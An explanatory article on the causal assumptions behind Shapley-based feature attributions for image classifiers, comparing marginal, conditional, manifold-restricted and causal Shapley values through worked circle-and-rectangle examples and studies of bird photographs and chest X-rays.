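# Causal Assumptions Behind Feature-Level Attributions for Image Classifiers

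## What does a feature-level attribution claim about an image classifier?

A feature-level attribution is a set of scores that breaks down one output of an image classifier into contributions from features a person can name, such as a bird's beak or wing shape. Engineers use these scores to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, and scientists sometimes hope to learn from them about what the images show, such as birds or lungs, as well as about the classifier. Most of these uses depend on a causal reading, in which a score of 0.3 for wing shape means that a different wing shape would have changed the output by about 0.3. Whether that is true depends on assumptions about the classifier, the feature and how the images were produced, and calculating the scores does not test these assumptions.

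An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels and returns a score for each class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. An attribution concerns the score for one class at a time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write this score as f(x), where x is the image. The score may be a probability or the logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. Analysts have to state which they use, since contributions on one scale do not carry over to the other.

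### From pixels to named features

The older kind of attribution gives every pixel a score, producing a heatmap that shows only locations. A saliency map, for instance, shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so bright spots mark where a small change in the image would move the score most.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ran into this limit with a network that sorted bird photographs into nine groups with about 87% accuracy. They applied two popular methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one image, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory, set out below. Both highlighted parts of the bird. But wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing doesn't show which of the two mattered. They found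 the same problem with chest X-rays, where fluid around the lung can affect the same region as air around the lung.

A feature attribution assigns scores to the items in a feature list, a set of named properties that the analyst has chosen. These are usually image regions, annotated concepts or directions inside the network.

Image regions are the easiest features to handle. Software cuts the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and treats each patch as present or absent, so nobody has to label anything. LIME makes a patch absent by replacing it with an average of its neighbours, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. But a region that an analyst names "wing" still combines shape, colour and pattern.

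Annotated concepts come from people who label images one by one. The bird collection that Sani and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes each, which they merged into 26 broader ones. For the X-rays, they took seven findings from radiologists' reports. A concept like "curved beak" has no patch of its own that software could paint over, so analysts often make a table listing each image's concepts and the classifier's output. They then fit a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the output from the concepts. Scores from a surrogate describe the classifier only as well as the surrogate approximates it. Analysts must also choose the concepts beforehand. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this becomes restrictive when the relevant cues are entangled or not all known.

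Each layer of a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for the direction in this space that corresponds to a concept such as stripes. They recorded the activations for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They took the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary as the "stripes" direction. For each zebra photograph, they then computed whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score, and they reported the share of photographs where it does. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts with consistent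 results.

More recent work learns the directions from the data. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one image, in the hope that each number tracks one concept. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains one on a vision model without labels. The researcher then names each concept by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and guessing what they share.

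### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In an attribution the features are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Let N be the feature list, with n features on it. The value function v(S) is the rule that gives the expected output when only the features in the subset S are known or set. The Shapley value of feature i is then

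$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction is the probability that, if the features line up in random order, exactly the members of S stand ahead of i. So the Shapley value is the feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features can join. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

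$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})]$$

The scores always sum to v(N) − v(∅). In any single order, the contributions add up to this difference because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since each order gives the same total, the average over orders does too. When the features are regions that cover the whole picture, v(N) is the actual output and v(∅) is the average output over the reference distribution, meaning the images or values that stand in for absent features, so the scores add up to the output minus that average. The property is weaker for annotated concepts. Concepts such as "curved beak" and "red wing" do not fully determine a photograph, so v(N) is only the expected output for pictures with those concepts, and no feature is credited with the effect of anything else that distinguishes this picture.

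Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the value function is fixed, Shapley's is the only additive division with a few reasonable properties, one of which is that the scores add up to a fixed total. That proof is a good part of SHAP's appeal, but it doesn't determine the value function, and the scores depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a picture shows both a beak and feathers, and 0 otherwise. We give it a picture that shows both, and fill in absent features from a reference picture that has neither. Adding the beak raises the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, and the same holds for the feathers, so each scores 1/2. If the reference picture instead has feathers but no beak, the feathers never change the output, and the beak scores 1. Sarpong and Commey use the same arithmetic, for the product of two numbers, to show that two attributions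 can disagree without either containing a mistake, because they compare the input with different references.

The reference is usually a collection of images. Marginal SHAP fills in absent features from their overall distribution, while conditional SHAP fills them in from their distribution given the known features. The two methods generally give different attributions when features are correlated.

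### Causal graphs, interventions, confounders and colliders

Interpreting an attribution causally requires concepts that the Shapley formula lacks. In a causal graph, each variable is a dot, and an arrow runs from a variable to each variable it directly affects. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. This removes the arrows into X, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*).

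Suppose a photographer takes half of her bird pictures at a lake, where 90% of the birds are ducks, and half in a wood, where 10% are. Water shows in every lake picture and in no woodland picture, so a picture that shows water has a 90% chance of showing a duck. Now suppose she places a tub of water in the frame of every picture. This is the intervention do(water = visible). The tub doesn't change which birds she photographs, so the chance of a duck is now 50%, the share over all her pictures. The location is a confounder, a common cause of the water and the duck. If nobody has recorded it, it is a hidden confounder.

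A collider is a common effect of two variables, rather than a common cause. Suppose a magazine editor prints photographs that are sharp or show a rare bird, and rejects the rest. Sharpness and rarity are unrelated among the submitted photographs, but every blurred photograph that gets printed shows a rare bird. Selecting on a common effect has created an association between its causes. An analyst who controls for as many variables as possible will remove some confounding but may well create collider bias.

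A causal effect is identifiable if it can be computed from observed data alone once the causal graph is known. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) summarises three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a do-operator as one without it, and reports a proof that an effect is not identifiable if the rules cannot remove the do-operator.

### Three causal questions behind one score

In the X-ray classifier example, effusion (fluid around the lung) might get a high score for the output "pneumonia". A reader may interpret this score as an answer to any of three causal questions.

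One possible claim is about the input effect, which is how the output changes when someone changes some of the classifier's input values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) frame attribution this way in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers fed to the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change the numbers without changing the object. This framing requires only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output. For the X-ray, the question is how the score would change if the pixel values over the fluid changed, whether or not any patient could have produced the resulting image.

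The feature effect is how the classifier's output would change if the depicted feature were different and the image changed with it. This is what most people have in mind when they talk about a concept's effect. If a patient with an effusion had not had one, for example, the X-ray would have differed in many pixels, perhaps including some outside the fluid. Sani and colleagues study this effect using a standard from the philosopher James Woodward, under which X helps explain Y if some intervention on X would change the distribution of Y. They acknowledge that treating named features as causes of the output is an approximation, because the classifier computes its output from pixels.

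Finally, an attribution could be read as a claim about what causes the real-world label, for example that effusion causes pneumonia. Often the infection causes the effusion, so draining the fluid does not remove the infection. The classifier may still rightly depend heavily on the fluid, since a symptom can be excellent evidence. A high effusion score could therefore be correct as an input effect and as a feature effect but badly misleading about the cause of the disease.

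Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study this last interpretation, using a value function that predicts the true label. Their example is a blood test for diabetes on a patient who ate breakfast against instructions. The glucose reading is a collider, because both diabetes and carbohydrates raise it. In their model, ignoring random noise, a glucose reading of 129 results from a carbohydrate intake of 110 in a healthy patient or 10 in a diabetic patient. Given the glucose reading, high carbohydrate intake is therefore evidence against diabetes and gets a negative Shapley value. This value correctly describes the evidence, but interpreting it causally would wrongly imply that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

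Sarpong and Commey list three claims that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that one more unit of it would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. In their view, no standard method supports any of these without strong additional assumptions. That seems too severe for the input effect, where Janzing and colleagues need few assumptions. The claim about one more unit, however, fails even for a linear model with independent inputs, where Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the input's weight times its difference from the average. With a weight of 0.2, a value of 4 and an average of 1, the score is 0.6, but one more unit changes the output by 0.2.

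An experimenter who can intervene on features directly can compare their attribution scores with their causal effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it classified film reviews as positive or negative. They switched features off or amplified them and measured the change in the model's output. They argue that ranking features by the size of their effect is distinct from getting the direction of the effect right, that each needs its own test, and that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. Their evidence comes from text, but nothing in their argument is specific to text.

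### Circles and rectangles

A simple classifier lets us calculate all these quantities by hand. The example adapts a simulation by Sani and colleagues, who generated 5,000 small black-and-white images of bars, circles and rectangles and trained a network on them. In the simpler version, each image has a 50% chance of containing a circle. A rectangle appears in 80% of the images with a circle and 20% of those without. The classifier gives a score of 0.9 to images with a circle and 0.1 to images without one, whether or not there is a rectangle.

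| | Rectangle | No rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 40% of images, score 0.9 | 10% of images, score 0.9 |
| No circle | 10% of images, score 0.1 | 40% of images, score 0.1 |

The average score is 0.5, so an image with a circle and a rectangle scores 0.4 above average. A Shapley calculation that includes both shapes as features divides that 0.4 between them.

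## When does a SHAP value measure the effect of the classifier's own inputs?

A SHAP calculation divides the 0.4 between the circle and the rectangle according to how it treats a shape whose presence is unknown. Marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.4 to the circle, the only shape that affects the score. Conditional SHAP gives 0.28 to the circle and 0.12 to the rectangle. Janzing and colleagues showed that the marginal calculation averages over real interventions on the classifier's inputs. Their result holds only if the calculation covers every input and someone could set the inputs one at a time.

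To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that the classifier receives a 1 or 0 for the circle and a 1 or 0 for the rectangle instead of pixels.

### From an intervention to an average

The derivation gives each feature two variables, the true feature of the object and its copy X_j, which is the number the program receives. The program computes its output Y = f(X_1, ..., X_n) from the copies. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from each true feature to its copy and from each copy to Y. The true features may affect one another or share causes in any way, but no arrow runs from one copy to another.

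Now someone overwrites the inputs in a subset T with the values x_T and leaves the remaining inputs alone. Write T̄ for the remaining inputs. The expected output is the output for each possible setting of the remaining inputs, weighted by the probability of that setting after the intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\sum_{x_{\bar T}} f(x_T,x_{\bar T})\,P(x_{\bar T}\mid do(X_T=x_T))$$

The intervention removes the arrows into X_T and changes nothing else. The remaining inputs still copy their true features, and no chain of arrows leads to them from X_T. Their distribution is therefore the same as before, so P(x_T̄ | do(X_T = x_T)) = P(x_T̄), and

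$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\sum_{x_{\bar T}} f(x_T,x_{\bar T})\,P(x_{\bar T})=\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})]$$

The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP uses P(x_T̄ | x_T) in place of P(x_T̄). That would be correct for someone who sees a circle in a picture and infers that there is probably a rectangle too, but not for someone who overwrites the circle's number, because they learn nothing about the rectangle by doing so.

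P(x_T̄) is a joint distribution, so the absent features keep their correlations with one another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "joint-marginal" variant that draws each absent feature independently, which breaks those correlations too. Its scores therefore don't match the intervention in the derivation.

The derivation doesn't use the arrows among the true features, so it doesn't require knowing whether circles cause rectangles in the world. Intervening on the true features, for example by drawing a circle on the paper before the camera takes its picture, would require a causal graph of the world, which do-Shapley values start from.

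But this result depends on two conditions that the notation leaves implicit. First, f(x_T, x_T̄) gives the output only if T and T̄ together contain everything the classifier receives. Suppose the classifier also received the picture's brightness, but the analyst estimated the output from the two shapes alone. If pictures with rectangles tended to be brighter, the rectangle's attribution would include the effect of brightness. Second, it must be possible to set each input without changing the rest. A program can do this for any pixel or region, but not for wing shape and wing pattern, which occupy the same pixels. The result therefore applies directly to attributions over regions that cover the whole picture. With annotated concepts, it applies to the surrogate, which receives the concepts as separate inputs, but it doesn't yet establish anything about the image classifier behind the surrogate.

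Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectation was the right quantity, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation made it worse. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used packages take the marginal approach. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, also do so by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

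### How a rectangle gets credit for a circle

For the image with both shapes, the two value functions differ in only one place.

| Known features | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Circle | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rectangle | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When only the rectangle is known, marginal SHAP fills in the circle from all images, half of which have one, and gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Conditional SHAP fills it in from the images with a rectangle, 80% of which have a circle, and gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The marginal scores are then

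$$\phi_{\text{circle}}=\tfrac12(0.90-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.50)=0.40,\qquad \phi_{\text{rectangle}}=\tfrac12(0.50-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.90)=0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_{\text{circle}}=\tfrac12(0.90-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.74)=0.28,\qquad \phi_{\text{rectangle}}=\tfrac12(0.74-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.90)=0.12$$

Erasing the rectangle would not change the classifier's output. The rectangle's conditional score of 0.12 comes from how often the two shapes appear together in the image collection. If each shape still appears in half of the images, and p is the share of images with a rectangle that also have a circle, the rectangle's score is 0.4 × (p − 0.5). For the same classifier, the score is therefore 0 when the shapes are unrelated (p = 0.5) and 0.20 when they always appear together (p = 1), in which case the two shapes split the credit equally.

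The rectangle can have a nonzero Shapley value even though it doesn't affect the classifier's output. Janzing and colleagues point out that a feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if adding it never changes the value function. Here, adding the rectangle first raises the conditional value function from 0.50 to 0.74.

They also compared the two methods on linear models, taking an input's true attribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. In one set of tests, they simulated correlated inputs and gave some a weight of zero. In another, they used 10,299 smartphone motion recordings with 561 features each, and 1,000 times they picked four features at random and predicted one from the other three. They report that marginal SHAP was more accurate, but this was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model marginal SHAP computes exactly the product they took as the true attribution.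 The experiments show how far conditional SHAP departs from that standard, but the justification for the standard has to come from the derivation.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP measures how much knowing a feature changes the score one should expect. Someone who knows only that an image contains a rectangle should expect a score of 0.74 instead of 0.50, and the rectangle's SHAP value of 0.12 reflects this increase. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by both people who introduced SHAP, argues that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. It calls marginal SHAP true to the model and conditional SHAP true to the data, and says the choice depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

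Their example in favor of marginal SHAP is a bank's loan model. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation needs to be about that bank's particular model. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset the features to the average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal SHAP. As with the linear models above, this result is largely algebraic, because a linear model's marginal SHAP value equals the change that resetting the feature would produce.

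Their other example comes from cancer biology, where a researcher uses the model only to learn about the genes. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 of those genes, chosen at random, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets most weights to zero and tends to keep only some of the genes in a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

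That is a real advantage, but it partly makes up for a weakness of the lasso. When Chen and colleagues switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, they could use marginal SHAP without losing the correlated genes. Spreading credit also has a drawback, because a gene with no effect on the drug response gets credit if it is correlated with a gene that has one.

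In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, as it should for an input the model never receives. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit and lowered the scores of the other features. They suggest using conditional SHAP to detect bias, since a model that never receives a sensitive attribute may still rely on it through correlated inputs. They add that an analyst could also find this out by checking the correlations directly.

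*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops statistics for conditional SHAP, but still says, in September 2026, that the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP "is not a settled matter". It will probably never be settled in general, because people want different things from attributions. However, the derivation shows that marginal SHAP is the right choice for measuring what happens when someone changes the classifier's inputs.

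### Pictures unlike any real one

A drawback of marginal SHAP is that it runs the classifier on mixtures of different images. To measure what a beak contributes to the score of a duck photograph, it may keep the beak and fill in all the other regions from a photograph of a motorway. Such an input lies off the data manifold, which is the part of input space that real data occupy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that marginal SHAP often produces combinations that could never occur, and that this can mislead when features are highly correlated. The joint-marginal variant produces even more of these combinations, yet the analysts in that study rated it the clearest.

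Impossible inputs matter because training does little to constrain a classifier's output on them. In an extreme version of the running example, the rectangle appears exactly when the circle does. Classifier A outputs 0.9 for images with a circle and 0.1 for the rest, and classifier B does the same for rectangles. The two agree on every real image, so no test on real images can distinguish them. For an image with both shapes, marginal SHAP gives the circle 0.40 and the rectangle 0 under A, and the reverse under B. It can distinguish the classifiers only by running them on a lone circle or a lone rectangle, which never occur. Conditional SHAP gives each shape 0.20 under both classifiers.

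Whether this counts against marginal SHAP depends on what the reader wants to know. A and B are different programs, and the difference will matter if the classifier is given a picture of a lone circle. An engineer who worries about new conditions would want to know about it, but a reader who only cares about pictures like those in the collection could reasonably call it irrelevant.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the dependence on unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, repeated an attack that other researchers had published in 2020. They built a classifier that decides by race alone for realistic records and by two meaningless columns for unrealistic ones. They tested it on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and on crime statistics for American communities. In both datasets, marginal SHAP ranked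 a meaningless column first more often than race. Conditional SHAP failed in the same way, but because the researchers had made the meaningless columns correlate with race.

Their remedy keeps the intervention but averages only over realistic results:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z]$$

Here Z is the region of realistic inputs. One way to compute these manifold-restricted values is to fill in the absent features as marginal SHAP does, discard the results that a second model classifies as unrealistic, and average the classifier's output over the rest. In the attack above, race ranks first by these values for most records, and a meaningless column never does.

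In a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, restricting interventional values to the data manifold made them more robust to changes in the function away from the data, but introduced a few causal errors. The simulation used two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that depends only on the first. Over 500 points, unrestricted interventional values always ranked the first input higher. Manifold-restricted values ranked the second, unused input higher for 4% of the points, and conditional SHAP did so for more than 30%. The researchers then changed the function only outside a region that held about 99.9% of the data. After this change, the unrestricted values ranked the second input higher for more than half of the points, and the restricted values did so for about 10%.

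A more serious problem is that the restriction can give a nonzero score to an input the classifier ignores. This does not happen in the original circle-and-rectangle collection, where all four combinations occur, so the restriction discards nothing and the scores stay at 0.40 and 0. It does happen with classifier A in the collection where the shapes always appear together. When only the rectangle is known, half of the fill-ins have no circle. The restriction discards these as unrealistic, so all the remaining images have a circle and the expected output is 0.9. The rectangle then scores ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20, the same as under conditional SHAP, although A ignores rectangles. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused input always gets zero if the realistic range of each input does not depend on the other inputs. Here the range does depend on them, so the guarantee does not apply.

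They acknowledge that causal accuracy suffers most when realistic inputs are sparse in the space of possible inputs. This is true of photographs, since almost every possible grid of pixels looks like noise. Their main experiments used simulated and tabular data, so the results do not show how well the method would work for images. A strict test of realism would accept a filled-in photograph only if the new regions fitted the old ones, which brings the calculation close to conditional SHAP, while a lenient test would again allow implausible images such as ducks on a motorway.

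### Zero scores for inputs that matter

Suppose none of these problems arises: the inputs are independent, every combination is realistic, and both versions of SHAP agree. A SHAP value can still be far from the effect of changing an input in the image at hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example, which carries over to circles and rectangles. Let each of the four combinations make up a quarter of the images, and let a new classifier produce these outputs, on a scale that is not limited to probabilities:

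| | Rectangle | No rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 |
| No circle | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For the image with both shapes, the classifier's output is 1. The expected output is 0.75 if nothing is known, 1 if only the circle is known, 1.25 if only the rectangle is known, and 1 if both are. The circle's SHAP value is therefore ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (−0.25) = 0, and the rectangle's is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. Yet removing the circle would raise the output to 1.5, while removing the rectangle would leave it at 1, so anyone who used the SHAP values to decide which shape to change would pick the wrong one.

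Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have been building such cases since 2023. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In the table above, the circle alone guarantees an output of 1, so the circle is relevant and the rectangle is not. They call SHAP scores misleading when a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

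In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) imagine a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their background or subject. For an honours science student from a city, honours status has a SHAP value of 0, city background about 0.08 and subject −0.5. If the college changes only its predictions for non-honours arts students, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, honours status moves to the top of the ranking, even though the tree still predicts one activity for every honours student.

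They also checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no variables. The most common of the problems they list occurred in more than 99% of these functions. In the most extreme problem, every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. This never occurred, and they needed variables or outputs with more than two values to produce it. The failures can also occur when the output has no abrupt jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous function of two real-valued inputs whose scores mislead in the same way.

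Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP makes no difference here, because the inputs are independent. Replacing the average over many images with a single reference image does not help either. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 1 if the first input is 1, and twice the second input otherwise. When both inputs are 1 and both reference inputs are 0, the first input gets a SHAP value of 0 and the second gets 1, although only changing the first would change the output.

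A bigger change to the value function does help. Létoffé and colleagues replaced the classifier's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then ran the usual SHAP software on the result. They tested this on six small decision trees with a total of 112 possible inputs. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of those inputs, and the modified version never did. The misranking in those trees therefore came from the size of the tree's outputs for other inputs. For a yes-or-no classifier, the replacement makes no substantive difference, so the problems with yes-or-no functions remain.

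They also use a value function that equals 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the table above, fixing the circle guarantees the output and fixing the rectangle does not, so the circle scores 1 and the rectangle 0. They prove that with this value function a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The Shapley formula is unchanged, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that the flaws come solely from the value function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, responds to the critique by proposing other Shapley-based measures.

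In the example with independent shapes, the ordinary value function is causally correct, because all four expected outputs are correct interventional expectations. Setting the circle's input raises the expected output by 0.25 when the rectangle is unset and lowers it by 0.25 when the rectangle is set. Both effects are real, and they cancel. The rectangle's score of 0.25 also reflects a real effect, because the rectangle raises the output of images without a circle by 2. The scores therefore correctly divide up the difference between this output and the average. They do not measure how the output would change if someone changed one input of this image and kept the others. An analyst can find that without Shapley values, by running the classifier twice.

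The replacement also has drawbacks for anyone who wants effect sizes. Its scores always add up to 1, whatever the classifier's output, so a score of 0.3 cannot mean a change of 0.3 in the output. Computing them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, even for some simple classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. A guarantee also has to hold for every way of filling in the other features, however unrealistic. For a photograph, some unusual combination of the remaining pixels could probably change almost any prediction, so a strict guarantee might require fixing most of the picture. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs.

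They also ran that version on a network that reads images of handwritten digits. For 20 test images, they compared the five highest-ranked pixels under their scores and under SHAP, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.0 and the maximum was 0.06. On a dataset of iris flowers with only four features, the average was 0.84. Two reasonable methods could easily produce the low overlap seen on digits, because each image has 784 pixels and neighbouring ones carry much the same information, so the methods could choose different pixels from the same pen stroke.

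## What further assumptions are needed when the features are concepts instead of pixels?

Marginal SHAP measures the effects of a classifier's inputs if someone can set each input without changing the rest. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, not concepts such as wing shape. To give a bird rounder wings, an experimenter would have to repaint some pixels or photograph a different bird, and the classifier's output could depend on which they did and on what else changed along with the wing. Interpreting a score for "wing shape" causally therefore requires a causal model that connects the concept to the pixels.

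### Two causal pictures

In one causal model, concepts cause the image and the image causes the output. The wing shape, the light and the location are properties of the scene, which the camera records as pixels. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines a concept's effect as the change in the expected output when someone sets the concept in the process that generates the image. Intervening on the wing's shape therefore means changing the scene and taking a new photo, so anything that depends on the shape, such as the wing's shadow, changes too.

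In the other view, features are functions of the pixels. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, argue that pixels do not cause the features of an image but constitute them, as atoms constitute a table. In their view, it must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect separately, at least to some extent, and nobody can change a feature of an image without changing its pixels. They intervene on a feature by replacing the image with one in which that feature has a new value and the other features in their model keep theirs. This leaves the scene in front of the camera unchanged.

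This definition suits their problem because they construct the feature to fit the behaviour they study, so that two images share a value of the feature exactly when they have the same effect on the behaviour. Sani and colleagues considered using the method for classifiers but decided against it. A classifier's output is a fixed function of the pixels, so images with the same effect are images with the same output, and the feature need not match anything a bird expert could name.

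Many different images can share the same named features, such as wing shape, and the classifier may give them different outputs. The instruction "make the wing pointed and keep the other listed features" therefore fits many possible images, and the measured effect depends on which one the editor produces. Sani and colleagues address this by approximating the output as a function of high-level features, some of them unrecorded, plus independent random error. This approximation is reasonable if the remaining details of the image matter little or vary at random.

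### What the feature list has to satisfy

Analysts who work from a table of concepts also assume that the table records the concepts correctly. The X-ray labels that Sani and colleagues used came from software that searched radiologists' reports for findings. If a radiologist saw a small effusion but did not mention it, the table listed it as absent.

Errors like this can move credit to the wrong feature. The earlier classifier gives 0.9 to images with a circle and 0.1 to the rest. If annotators get the circle wrong in a random 10% of images but always get the rectangle right, 97% of the images labelled with both shapes really contain a circle, and their average score is 0.878. Of the images labelled with only a circle, 69% really contain one, and the average is 0.654. A surrogate fitted to these labels will therefore add 0.224 for a rectangle when the image is also labelled with a circle.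 For an image labelled with both shapes, marginal SHAP on the surrogate then gives the circle 0.27 and the rectangle 0.11. With correct labels, it would give them 0.40 and 0.

The second causal picture also assumes that an editor can change each feature alone. Chalupka and colleagues point out that this can be difficult when features share pixels, as average brightness and the presence of a shape do. Suppose an image is plain grey, with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding a black rectangle over a fifth of it lowers the average brightness to 0.4. To restore the average, the editor has to lighten the rest of the image to 0.625, which makes the rectangle stand out more. In a plain white image, nothing can be lightened, so no edit can add the rectangle and keep the average brightness the same. Chalupka and colleagues accept that some interventions are impossible,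 but reply that physical constraints usually restrict experiments on other variables even more. A SHAP calculation will still give the rectangle and the brightness separate scores, even when no image could show one changing without the other.

The problem is worse when one feature determines another. Chalupka and colleagues note that x and 2x cannot be two distinct causes, and Sani and colleagues assume that no feature on their list determines another. Annotated datasets can easily violate this assumption. The bird photographs came with separate yes-or-no attributes for solid, spotted, striped and multi-coloured backs, and a bird with a solid back does not have a spotted one. Sani and colleagues merged the four into a single attribute, mainly to simplify the computation, but this also removed the dependence.

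Suppose a feature list contains both "circle" and "round shape", and the only round shapes in the collection are circles. A surrogate can assign the whole effect to "circle", assign it all to "round shape" or split it between them, and each version fits the data equally well. Marginal SHAP could therefore give "circle" 0.40, 0 or, with an even split, 0.20. When circles and rectangles always appeared together, an analyst could still draw a lone circle and run the classifier on it, but nobody can draw a circle that isn't round.

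Wing shape and wing pattern are a milder case. They occupy the same pixels, but neither determines the other, since a spotted wing can be pointed or rounded. An editor could repaint the spots without changing the outline. Methods that hide regions can't separate the two, because hiding the wing removes both. A surrogate can separate them if the collection has enough birds with each combination of shape and pattern. If every pointed wing is spotted, the surrogate divides the credit arbitrarily. Longer feature lists make missing combinations more likely, which Sani and colleagues gave as a reason for merging their bird attributes.

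The list must also include every feature that affects the output, and there must be no hidden confounder that affects both a listed feature and the output.

### When one feature causes another

Suppose a classifier gives a high duck score to any picture with a duck and ignores water. Retouching the water out of a finished photograph doesn't change the score, because the duck is still there. Draining the lake before the photograph is taken lowers the score, because the ducks leave. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier relies on water should edit the photograph. A conservationist who uses the classifier to count ducks, and wants to know how a drought would change the counts, needs to know the effect of draining the lake.

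Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, developed an attribution for the second kind of question. Where Janzing and colleagues had intervened on the copies that a program receives, Heskes and colleagues intervene on the true features. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,P(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))$$

where S̄ stands for the absent features. These now have the distribution they would have after the intervention. If S contains a cause of an absent feature, that feature's distribution shifts, but if S contains only its effects, it does not. The result is a do-Shapley value, because its value function is the expected output after an intervention in a stated causal model.

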